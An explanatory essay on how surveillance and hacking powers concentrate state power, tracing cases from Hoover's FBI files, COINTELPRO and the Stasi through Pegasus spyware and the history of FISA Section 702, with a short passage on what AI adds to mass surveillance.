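# How surveillance and hacking capabilities concentrate power in the state, and what AI adds

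## How spying and hacking give an agency power

Security agencies are the parts of a state that spy, hack or police political threats. Examples include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in the United States, GCHQ in Britain and the Ministry of State Security in China. Such agencies intercept calls and messages, store records about large populations and break into computers abroad. These abilities help them catch spies and terrorists, but also give whoever controls the abilities power over others, including people who pose no threat and people whose job is to oversee the agencies. Most of the public record is American, because the United States has declassified and litigated more than other states.

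Officials argue that the state needs these intrusive capabilities to protect the public, because terrorists, foreign spies and criminals use the same phones and networks as everyone else. US officials say one such programme contributed to the killing of the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

### Collecting and reading

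In *AI and Spying* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes spying from surveillance. A private detective who bugs a house to hear what people say inside is spying, while one who follows a person to learn where they go, whom they meet and what they buy is conducting surveillance. American law and most people use "surveillance" for both, and that wider sense is more useful when the question is power.

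The detective's list of places, times and contacts resembles metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content. A phone bill, for example, shows the number, time and length of each call, but not what was said. Metadata can still reveal a great deal. Schneier imagines a search for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later moving apart. Their owners have probably held a secret meeting.

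That search works only if someone has kept the location of every phone, since nobody knew beforehand which two would matter. Bulk collection means gathering communications or records without first choosing individual suspects. A camera that photographs every car on a main road is another example. If a crime comes to light in March, the police can check the photographs for red cars that passed in February. A wiretap can't recover earlier calls, because it begins only when an officer picks a target.

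Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the American law at the centre of many of these disputes, falls somewhere between a wiretap and bulk collection. Congress passed it in 2008, and it lets agencies target foreigners abroad and collect their communications without an individual warrant for each target. Grayer (2026) explains in *FISA*, a guide for CNN, that the government can compel companies to give access to the "backbone" of the internet or to hand over the messages of a particular address. If an American writes to a target, those messages are collected too. Officials can later search the stored data for that American's messages, generally without a warrant. This kind of search is called a US-person query.

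Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and popular messaging apps use it even for everyday messages. An eavesdropper who copies the scrambled version can't use it without a way to decrypt it, as Herbert Lin notes in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*. But the metadata often stays visible. An agency that wants to read the message itself can try to weaken the encryption or break into one of the phones at either end, where the message has to be readable.

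### Breaking in

Some mistakes in software let an outsider in. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. According to Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. A zero-day is like a weak spot in a common front-door lock that a burglar finds before the locksmith does, where a tap makes the lock spring open. An exploit is the code that uses such a flaw, like the hammer the burglar taps with. On a phone, it might arrive inside an ordinary-looking text message.

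Lin describes a cyber weapon as having two parts, penetration, which gets it into a system, and a payload, the program that then copies files, deletes them or damages a machine. The UK government gives the example of a cyber operation that interferes with a terrorist's mobile phone so that he cannot reach his contacts.

Definitions of a cyber weapon differ on whether they include spying. The National Security Archive uses the political scientist Thomas Rid's definition, code meant to threaten or cause harm, which excludes much espionage. Lin's definition includes espionage. A practical reason to prefer it is that spying and sabotage differ only in their payload, and a victim who discovers an intruder usually cannot tell which is under way.

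Stuxnet, the best-known cyber weapon, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Many observers hold the United States, and possibly Israel, responsible. The attackers needed more than exploits. They first tested the program at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex, and Lin stresses that such weapons depend on accurate, detailed and timely information about the target. That information often comes from earlier hacking. So an agency that is good at spying can also be good at attacking, and each break-in may provide information needed for the next.

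### The agencies and the court

The NSA, part of the US Department of War, gathers foreign signals intelligence (communications and other electronic signals), protects government and military systems, and "enables computer network operations", in the words of its *Mission & Combat Support*. Combining spying with protection creates a lasting conflict, because a flaw in common software helps the NSA's spies but endangers the systems their colleagues defend.

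The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service, so, unusually, the same agency can keep a secret file on someone and arrest them. It had about 38,000 employees in April 2025, and its funding had grown by 83 percent since 2001 after adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). Its director reports to both the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

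Congress created that second post after the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed gaps between the agencies. The Director of National Intelligence heads a community of 18 organisations, according to the director's own office (ODNI). The director's power comes mainly from managing how the agencies spend the national intelligence budget and deciding what they should collect first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024).

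Judges review surveillance through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978. The Chief Justice picks eleven federal district judges to serve on it part-time for up to seven years. They meet in closed session and normally hear only from the government, although they can appoint outside experts to advise them. To wiretap someone in the United States, the government must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the judges review the agencies' rules for choosing targets and searching the data, but the agencies choose the individual targets.

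The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only one side, but it does not approve every individual application as submitted. Of 637 in 2023–24, the judges denied 29 in full or in part and substantially modified another 135, or about a quarter in total. They have also found legal or constitutional defects in Section 702 applications three times. But the judges depend heavily on what the government tells them, and the person under surveillance is not there to correct it.

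Britain divides spying and hacking among its agencies by place and method. GCHQ intercepts communications and defends networks, MI5 deals with threats at home, and MI6 spies overseas (College for National Security, *Guide to UK National Security Community*, 2025). The National Cyber Force, a partnership between the military and the intelligence agencies, carries out hacking operations. Three bodies oversee MI6: a commissioner's office, a tribunal that hears complaints, and a committee that reports to Parliament.

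China's Ministry of State Security combines much of this in one organisation. According to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025), it hunts foreign spies, monitors dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities, runs agents abroad and hacks. Foreigners know it mainly for the hacking, but Greitens points out that its origins and continuing focus are domestic, and that its leaders put the regime's security first.

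### Power over whom?

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make decisions and others are less able to check or remove them. Anyone who claims that a capability concentrates power needs to specify over whom.

Surveillance can give an agency power over ordinary citizens. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, a police platform combines camera footage, Wi-Fi data and checkpoint records and flags people as risky before they have done anything, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues. An agency can also use surveillance against political rivals, a smaller but more sensitive group. WSOC-TV reports that FBI analysts have improperly searched Section 702 data for information about state and federal political figures, and in connection with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021.

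Companies mostly encounter this power when an agency compels them to help with surveillance. Yahoo refused surveillance orders under a forerunner of Section 702 in 2007 and lost in court the following year. In 2022 another recipient, whose name is still secret, challenged a Section 702 order and won a change to it. Legislatures and courts lose power because they cannot check programmes they don't know about. Barez and colleagues list the American "Quiet Skies" programme, which secretly scored air travellers for risk, among the systems that lawmakers discovered only through leaks.

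Power can also move between parts of the same state. Until 2016, China's provincial governments had a large say over the staff and budgets of local state security bureaus. Reforms in 2016–17 moved that authority up to the Ministry of State Security. Edward Schwarck, an analyst quoted by Greitens, judges that the reforms "severed the commanding role" of the provinces. The shift required no new spying tool. Other states can lose power too, and Iran after Stuxnet is the clearest case.

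A capability that gives an agency power over one group may not give it power over another. Code that wrecks centrifuges is useless against a senator, but a flaw in ordinary phone software can work against both a foreign general and a local journalist, since they may carry the same model. Section 702 gives the agencies much more power over companies than over Congress. In June 2026 the House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, while Democrats were withholding support over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The law lapsed on 12 June. But Congress has less control than the vote suggests, because collection has continued under a one-year approval that the surveillance court gave in March, as the anoni.net community (2026) reports in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant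 dispute*.

### What turns a capability into power

A capability gives its owner more power when others lack it (exclusivity), when they cannot see it being used (secrecy), and when the owner can aim it at particular people (selectivity).

Exclusive access to an exploit can last for years. Exploits in RAND's study survived for 6.9 years on average, The Intercept (2017) reported, though about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. The market has since opened up. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and for the first time traced more of them to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The count includes only detected cases.

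A tool on sale to many governments still gives each of them power over people who don't have it. If dozens of governments can buy the same phone exploit, each gains an advantage over its own journalists, even though none gains much of one over the other governments.

Secrecy helps an agency keep capabilities that others lack. Lin observes that using a cyber weapon usually reveals the flaw it exploits, which the victim can then repair. Secrecy also prevents objections, since people can't challenge a search they don't know about. Barez and colleagues describe India's Central Monitoring System, which lets officials tap communications without going through the phone companies, so citizens have no way of knowing when it has happened. However, Schneier argues that people conform and censor themselves when they know they are being watched, an effect that depends on the public knowing about the surveillance.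 An agency may therefore be happy for the public to know that it watches people, as long as judges don't learn who its targets are.

A capability that can't be aimed at chosen targets may do great damage without giving its owner power over anybody. In 1988 a programmer named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that, because of a mistake he made, crashed computers across the early internet. It reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the total, but gave him no leverage over their owners. Bulk collection is also indiscriminate when the data is gathered, but it becomes selective later, when an analyst searches for a name.

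Hacking and surveillance differ in how well they can keep meeting all three conditions at once. Every use of an exploit risks exposing it, so its owner has reason to save it for a few valuable targets. A database can be searched repeatedly without being used up. The main limit on mass searches of conversations has been labour, because people had to listen to the conversations and interpret them.

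AI models in December 2026 can do much of that listening. They can reduce an hour of talk to a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. AI systems can also recognise faces and follow individuals across a city. Charrier and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that attackers would use AI to find software flaws and write exploits faster. By December, the strongest models could find unknown flaws and break into hardened test networks on their own.

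## How private information on politicians and critics becomes leverage

An agency gains leverage over someone in stages. It collects private information, then indexes it so that an official can quickly find everything it holds on one person. Officials can then disclose selected items, threaten to disclose them, or use them to wreck a marriage or a career. If enough people expect this, the agency's overseers may start to leave it alone. That last stage is the hardest to prove, because a senator who drops an inquiry out of fear rarely records the reason.

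The fullest evidence is about the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it from 1924 until his death in 1972. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Senator Frank Church questioned former officials and read internal memos from the FBI, the CIA and the NSA.

### Hoover's files

FBI headquarters had compiled more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). A typical file covered more than one person or group, and clerks could look up each person or group in a general name index.

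White House aides could ask the FBI for a "name check", a search of its existing files. Name checks were fast because they involved no new investigation, but this also meant that nobody checked old allegations in the files. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes many such requests. Late in the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson's aide Bill Moyers asked for name checks on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent, and the FBI reported on two of them. In 1967, after seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam, the White House asked for and got information on each. Some of it was mundane, such as an entry recording that George McGovern had spoken at a pacifist group's rally.

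In 1961 and 1962 Attorney General Robert Kennedy authorised wiretaps in an inquiry into foreign lobbying over sugar import quotas. The FBI passed on what lobbyists were saying about which congressmen might change their votes. It later concluded that the taps "contributed heavily to the Administration's success" in passing the law it wanted. The FBI had an interest in thinking so, but this is still unusually direct evidence that surveillance helped a president get his way in Congress.

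Hoover also sent presidents and their staff information they had not asked for. He wrote to Robert Kennedy, for example, that a group planned to publish allegations about President Kennedy's private life. Such a letter was useful to the Kennedys, but it also showed them what the FBI knew, so they could read it as a favour or a warning.

Presidential requests for such information were sensitive too. A White House aide once told Cartha DeLoach, a senior FBI official, that President Johnson wanted no record of a request for information about Robert Kennedy's links to certain officials. DeLoach made one anyway, and later said he thought any White House instruction should be on record. The record also gave the FBI written proof of what the president had asked for.

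J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI's most delicate papers in his own office. Had they been in the general files, Congress could have subpoenaed them and senior Justice Department officials could have reviewed them. This collection, called the Official and Confidential File, had 164 folders and about 17,700 pages when he died, according to *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990). It included derogatory information on Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson, who was twice the Democratic candidate for president.

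Hoover's assistant Helen Gandy destroyed a second office file in the weeks after he died. She told a House subcommittee in 1975 that it had held only personal papers. Theoharis and Schipper doubt this, because Hoover had moved eight folders out of that file in 1971 and all eight concerned official business. One described a procedure for concealing his approval of illegal break-ins. John Mohr, another senior FBI official, denied at the same hearing that Hoover kept files for political purposes, according to a staff summary by Kevin Tiernan. The dispute cannot be settled because the file no longer exists.

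### COINTELPRO and Martin Luther King

Under COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", the FBI went beyond collecting information and secretly attacked people and groups. The program targeted the Communist Party from 1956, and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the student New Left. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists its purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order, the last of which could cover almost any protest.

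Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed those members to attack. They sent the leader of a Chicago street gang a letter saying that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for you", hoping he would retaliate. A field office reported that its letter accusing a woman of infidelity had "contributed very strongly" to the end of her marriage. The agents' intent is clear, but they had reason to exaggerate their successes, and the Church Committee accepted that it is sometimes hard to prove that a programme caused a target's misfortunes.

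The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King went furthest. After his "I Have a Dream" speech in August 1963, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". That October, Robert Kennedy authorised a wiretap at King's current address or any future one. The FBI interpreted this to include hotel rooms and the homes of friends he stayed with. Agents also hid microphones in his hotel rooms for nearly two years. They wanted to learn whether Communists were influencing him and to obtain details of his private life that would discredit him. The Church Committee found that Kennedy apparently never learned about the microphones.

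The FBI then mailed King a tape from those microphones, with an anonymous letter. King and his advisers took the letter as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. One agent testified that the tape was meant to destroy his marriage. On either reading, this comes closer to outright blackmail than anything else in the FBI's record. It failed, and King kept leading the movement until he was murdered in 1968.

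Several officials heard that the FBI was also offering such material to reporters. When Burke Marshall, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, asked the FBI about one report, an FBI official passed on a message from Hoover that Marshall was a "damned liar". Marshall and Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach took another report to Johnson, who promised to contact Hoover, but neither man knew whether Johnson did.

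### Programmes that outgrew their purpose

The NSA and the CIA had foreign missions, but three of their programmes that began with foreign intelligence questions ended up gathering information about large numbers of Americans.

| Programme | First purpose | Whom it came to cover | Church Committee's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK (1945–75) | Coded telegrams of foreign targets | Americans sending or receiving international telegrams | Millions of telegrams obtained; in later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month |
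| Watch lists, called MINARET from 1969 (early 1960s–1973) | Travel to Cuba and other communist countries; threats to the president | Antiwar and civil rights activists | About 1,200 American names from 1967 to 1973; about 2,000 reports |
| CHAOS (1967–73) | Foreign influence on American protest | Protesters and their organisations | About 300,000 people indexed; files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 groups |

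SHAMROCK was a wartime arrangement that continued after the war. In August 1945 Army officers asked three telegraph companies for continued access to foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the Attorney General protect them from lawsuits. The NSA later took over the programme. Two of the companies gave the agency access to virtually all the international telegrams they carried, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The NSA never told them that it was analysing Americans' messages.

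The original purpose was probably genuine. But the foreign telegrams came mixed with everyone else's, and once the NSA had copies, other agencies could ask it to look for particular names. Analysts used watch lists of these names to pick messages out of the intercepted traffic.

In October 1967 General William Yarborough, the head of Army intelligence, asked the NSA whether foreign governments were controlling "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented". The FBI supplied about 950 of the 1,200 American names on the NSA's watch list. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the activists or control over them.

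NSA staff marked MINARET reports Top Secret, left the agency's name off them and gave them no serial numbers. The committee concluded that the reason for this secrecy was that American citizens were involved. Most of the messages were personal and innocuous. The programme ended in 1973, after the Justice Department questioned its legality.

The NSA also kept a much larger index of people mentioned in the communications it intercepted. It included 73,000 US citizens, according to *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens*. One was Senator Walter Mondale, a member of the Church Committee, which was investigating the NSA. An entry did not mean that the NSA had targeted the person or that anyone had used the file against them.

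Tom Charles Huston coordinated a 1970 plan to expand illegal surveillance. He later told the committee that the danger of such programmes was that officials would start with people carrying bombs, move on to people carrying picket signs, and end with anyone who had the opposing candidate's bumper sticker on their car.

Domestic intelligence uncovered some real threats of violence. FBI informants reported a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks. A name check on people seeking press passes led investigators to a plot to assassinate a visiting head of state, so the same index that President Johnson used against his critics may also have saved a life. The broad programmes yielded much less. Congressional auditors estimated that 1.3 percent of about 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to prosecution and conviction. The FBI objected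 that the figure left out its investigations of groups. The Church Committee recommended keeping domestic intelligence but limiting it to people's conduct, not their opinions and associations.

### Were Hoover's overseers afraid of him?

The Church Committee described a widespread and accurate belief in Congress that the FBI held derogatory information on politicians. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could compromise public men as effectively as surveillance itself. One reply in the Congressional Record was a demand for "proof – not speeches" that even his own telephone was bugged.

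Fear of the FBI can influence politicians even if their phones aren't tapped, so finding no wiretap would not have refuted Boggs. But that also makes his claim very hard to test, since almost any friendly act towards the FBI could count as evidence of fear.

According to an FBI memo, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic surveillance promised an FBI delegation in 1966 that he would not embarrass the FBI, and agreed not to call its witnesses. If the memo is accurate, he clearly deferred to the FBI, but his motive could have been fear, admiration or a wish to avoid a fight he would lose.

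People in the Nixon White House worried that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover might blackmail the president. In 1971 William Sullivan, a disaffected senior FBI official, warned that Hoover might use records of secret wiretaps on journalists and officials to keep his job. Sullivan then took the records from Hoover's offices and gave them to an assistant attorney general. Time reported that John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, later said Hoover "was not above blackmailing the President with this information". These accounts are good evidence that people near the president feared blackmail, but they do little to show that Hoover ever threatened it.

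Hoover's biographer Beverly Gage thinks the popular story exaggerates the role of blackmail. She accepts that he was skilled at it, but argues that nobody could last 48 years in office without support from above and below, in a passage that The Washington Times (2022) quotes and attacks. Michigan Public (2022) reports her view that presidents, members of Congress and a significant share of the public understood much of what he was doing and approved. Some reviewers attribute a stronger claim to her. The New Republic's *J. Edgar Hoover's Long Shadow* credits her with demolishing the idea that secret files on presidents kept him in office, and the Claremont Review of Books says she found no evidence that he gained his influence by blackmail. She is more guarded in *J. Edgar Hoover Tried to Destroy the Left — and Liberals Enabled Him*, an interview with Brenes (2022), where she rejects the picture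 of Hoover as a rogue actor but grants that he often acted in secret, with little accountability.

The Church Committee gives Gage's view considerable support, because it describes sources of Hoover's power that did not require secret files. It lists his ability to "inspire apprehension" alongside the FBI's reputation, his political support and the pressure of repeated crises. Katzenbach told the committee that the Attorney General, nominally Hoover's boss, took responsibility for the FBI's work, while Hoover's popularity protected him from the Attorney General.

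But people can approve only of what they know about. Katzenbach says in *Statement of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach, Former Attorney General of the United States* that some of the revelations greatly surprised him, although he had held senior office during some of the abuses. When the Justice Department finally investigated COINTELPRO in 1974, it agreed to work from summaries written by the FBI. The summary of the Chicago letter left out the supposed "hit". Hoover's power probably rested mostly on his popularity and his usefulness to presidents, while secrecy hid the actions most likely to erode that support. Fear of the files also added to his power, but nobody can say how much.

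Exposure did more to stop the abuses than supervision had. Many of the programmes ended only after Congress or the press revealed them or threatened to. In October 1975 President Ford's White House approved public testimony about the NSA's watch lists but still not about SHAMROCK, according to a memo by Duval (1975). Church made a public statement about SHAMROCK the following month, and in 1978 Congress passed the law that created the surveillance court.

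### The Stasi

East Germany had no equivalent of the Church Committee, the US Senate inquiry into abuses by intelligence agencies. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informants and about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one full-time employee for every 180 of the country's some 16 million inhabitants.

From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly relied on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), a method set out in detail in a 1976 directive. Officers used informants' reports to find a person's weak points. They then spread rumours that mixed true, embarrassing details with plausible lies, arranged failures at work, and set members of opposition groups against one another. These methods closely resembled those of COINTELPRO. *Zersetzung* suited a government that wanted respectability abroad, because it created no political prisoners for foreigners to protest about. Many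 victims learned who had caused their troubles only when they read their files in the 1990s.

None of this saved the regime. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans a way out, and Mikhail Gorbachev would not send Soviet troops to keep the government in power. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition and had warned the leadership about public discontent. But *Zersetzung* took many hours of work on each target, so the Stasi could use it to isolate a pastor or break up a reading group, but not to stop 70,000 marchers. Many of them wanted things the Stasi's files could not provide, such as free elections and the right to travel.

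### Spyware for hire

A government can now buy access to a person's phone, so it no longer needs a large secret police force like East Germany's Stasi to learn about their private life. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone, sometimes without the owner tapping anything, and then copy messages and photographs and switch on the microphone. Predator, sold by a group of companies called Intellexa, can do much the same. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against terrorism and serious crime.

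Poland is the clearest case of material from a phone harming a government's opponents. The state bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017, partly with money from a fund for victims of crime. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Pegasus users hacked the phone of the opposition senator Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, the year he ran his party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages. Citizen Lab also found traces of Pegasus on the phone of Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who had clashed with the government. After that government lost power, the new justice minister reported that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, some of them genuine criminal suspects. In November 2025, parliament lifted the immunity of Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, so that prosecutors could charge him with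 misusing the fund. He denies wrongdoing, and said in January 2026 that Hungary had granted him asylum.

In Greece the evidence linking spyware to the state is weaker. Citizen Lab found Predator spyware on the phone of financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis, and European Parliament technicians found an attempt to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who became leader of the opposition party PASOK. The national intelligence service had been wiretapping both men by conventional means. The government admitted tapping Androulakis but denied using Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor cleared state agencies of involvement with the spyware. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected with the companies behind Predator and suspended their sentences pending appeal.

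Mexico was an early customer for Pegasus, which it bought to fight drug cartels. In 2017 Citizen Lab and Mexican civil society groups reported that the journalist Carmen Aristegui, her teenage son and several anti-corruption campaigners had received text messages with links designed to install Pegasus. International experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students had received them too. Only one man has stood trial over the spying on Aristegui, and a judge acquitted him in January 2024 while accepting that the spying had taken place. In 2025 prosecutors opened an inquiry into allegations that former president Enrique Peña Nieto took bribes over the purchase of Pegasus, which he denies.

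The evidence from Greece and Mexico is mostly of hacking. In Poland, there is also evidence that hacked material was made public during an election. There is no proof in any of the three countries that a government used a hacked phone to blackmail someone. Successful blackmail would leave little trace, but the hacking alone is not enough to conclude that it happened.

American agencies have bought commercial spyware too. The FBI acquired Pegasus for testing and says it never used it in an investigation. The Commerce Department put Pegasus's maker, NSO, on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden barred agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had abused. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, another Israeli-founded spyware company, in September 2024, but the Biden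 administration paused it for review. In June 2025, Citizen Lab confirmed that Paragon's spyware had infected the phones of two European journalists. The Trump administration lifted the pause two months later.

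## How emergency surveillance powers become permanent

Emergency surveillance powers in the United States have often lasted because Congress wrote them into law after they became public. After an attack, a president starts a secret programme, and lawyers or judges approve it under a secret reading of the law. Years later, someone reveals it. Congress then passes a law that keeps most of the programme, adds some checks and sets an expiry date. Before that date, supporters warn that people will die if the law lapses, and Congress usually renews it. The main American example began in October 2001, and Congress is still arguing over it in December 2026.

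### The 1978 Act and the programme outside it

Before 1978, presidents of both parties claimed the power to wiretap for national security without asking a judge. The Church Committee's findings helped persuade Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a surveillance court and generally required its approval for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. The Act also made it a crime for officials to knowingly bypass its rules.

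Congress had planned for emergencies. The Attorney General could start a wiretap immediately, as long as the government went to the court within 24 hours. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap for 15 days without a court order, which would give Congress time to change the law.

President George W. Bush used neither route for the programme he secretly authorised on 4 October 2001, later known as Stellar Wind. The NSA intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when analysts believed one party had links to al-Qaida. It also collected phone and email metadata in bulk, mostly from people who were not suspected of anything. Bush renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, each time after a new assessment of the terrorist threat.

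John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about Stellar Wind. He wrote that the president's wartime powers overrode FISA. His successors found serious flaws in his reasoning, and in March 2004 the acting Attorney General, James Comey, refused to approve the program's renewal. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed parts of it when Comey and the FBI's director prepared to resign.

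The Justice Department kept the programme going by taking its parts to the surveillance court one at a time, with a new legal argument for each, starting with internet metadata in July 2004. The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. When a judge rejected the argument for intercepting messages in 2007, Congress passed a temporary law allowing the interception, which it replaced with Section 702 in 2008. The new law required the court to approve the agencies' rules every year and banned them from targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. It also protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

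By then few people outside the government could judge whether Stellar Wind had been worth it. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies, including the Justice Department and the NSA, jointly reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name a specific counterterrorism success that the program had directly contributed to.

### When every call record was "relevant"

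Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act weeks after the 2001 attacks and amended it in 2006. The section let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The obvious use was to obtain records such as a suspect's hotel bill. In May 2006 the government asked for all the call records of major phone companies. It argued that analysts could not know beforehand which calls would connect one terrorist to another, so they needed all the records, which made them all relevant.

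The court agreed, and renewed its orders about every 90 days. No judge wrote a full explanation of this reading until August 2013, after the programme had become public. The orders covered nearly every call record the companies held, but officials told the *Washington Post* in 2014 that the NSA was by then receiving under 30 percent of Americans' records because it had not kept up with the growth in mobile phone use.

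Analysts could search the records only for a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then look at everyone in contact with that number, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 75 new contacts, one search would take in more than 420,000 numbers. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had broken the reasonable-grounds rule by checking new records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard.

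Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, knew about the secret interpretation of the law but could not legally describe it. He warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

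### Snowden and the end of the phone programme

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first story, in the *Guardian*, published a court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, then examined the phone programme with access to classified files. It reported in January 2014 that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The nearest case was that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme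 lacked a proper legal basis.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about the law. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and this time the deadline worked against the agencies, because supporters of the existing programme did not have the votes to renew it. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the day after Section 215 expired, and bulk collection of phone records ended that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected to a particular number.

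In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records from this smaller system after discovering that companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019. The oversight board later found that the system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Congress let the underlying power lapse in March 2020.

Surveillance powers sometimes shrink. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk in 2011, after deciding that the results did not justify the effort. In 2017 it stopped "abouts" collection under Section 702, which gathered messages that merely mentioned a target's address, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. In both cases, the NSA gave up collection that was of limited use or that it had trouble doing lawfully. Section 702 as a whole is different because intelligence agencies value it highly.

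### How Section 702 reaches an American's messages

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the surveillance court a document called a certification. It describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and includes the agencies' rules for the court to review. Analysts must then record why they believe each target is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, send or receive that intelligence.

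The number of targets rose from about 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The 2001 programme was a response to al-Qaida, but certifications now also cover foreign governments, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking.

Suppose one target is a shipping agent in Dubai, and an importer in Ohio emails him about a late container. The importer's emails to the agent go into the database, though nobody suspects the importer of anything. If the FBI later becomes curious about the importer, an employee can search for the importer's email address and read the exchange. The search requires neither the probable cause nor the judge's order that wiretapping the importer would have required, because the government already has the messages.

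The search finds the importer's messages with the agent, but not the rest of the importer's mailbox. The FBI also receives only data about targets connected to its own full national security investigations, about 3 percent of the total in 2025. In 2014 the oversight board concluded unanimously that these limits made Section 702 a relatively poor tool for repressing dissent or monitoring activists. That is a good reason not to equate it with Hoover's files, but the limits give less protection to journalists, aid workers and members of Congress, whose jobs can involve a lot of contact with foreigners whom the agencies want to watch.

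### The FBI's searches

From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who reviewed FBI searches found that a growing number broke the rules. The rules required employees to have specific facts suggesting that each search would find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime, but many searched without them. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

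The violations continued and included searches for protesters, Capitol riot suspects and members of Congress, as well as one search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The analyst behind the donor search said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites an April 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches altogether.

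Much of this was carelessness. Until 2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the employee opted out, so some employees searched it without realising. With a tool for running many searches at once, one bad decision could cause thousands of violations. The published findings do not describe a White House request like the ones President Johnson made to Hoover's FBI. But a system that lets an employee search for 19,000 donors at once on a mistaken justification would also let a malicious employee do it.

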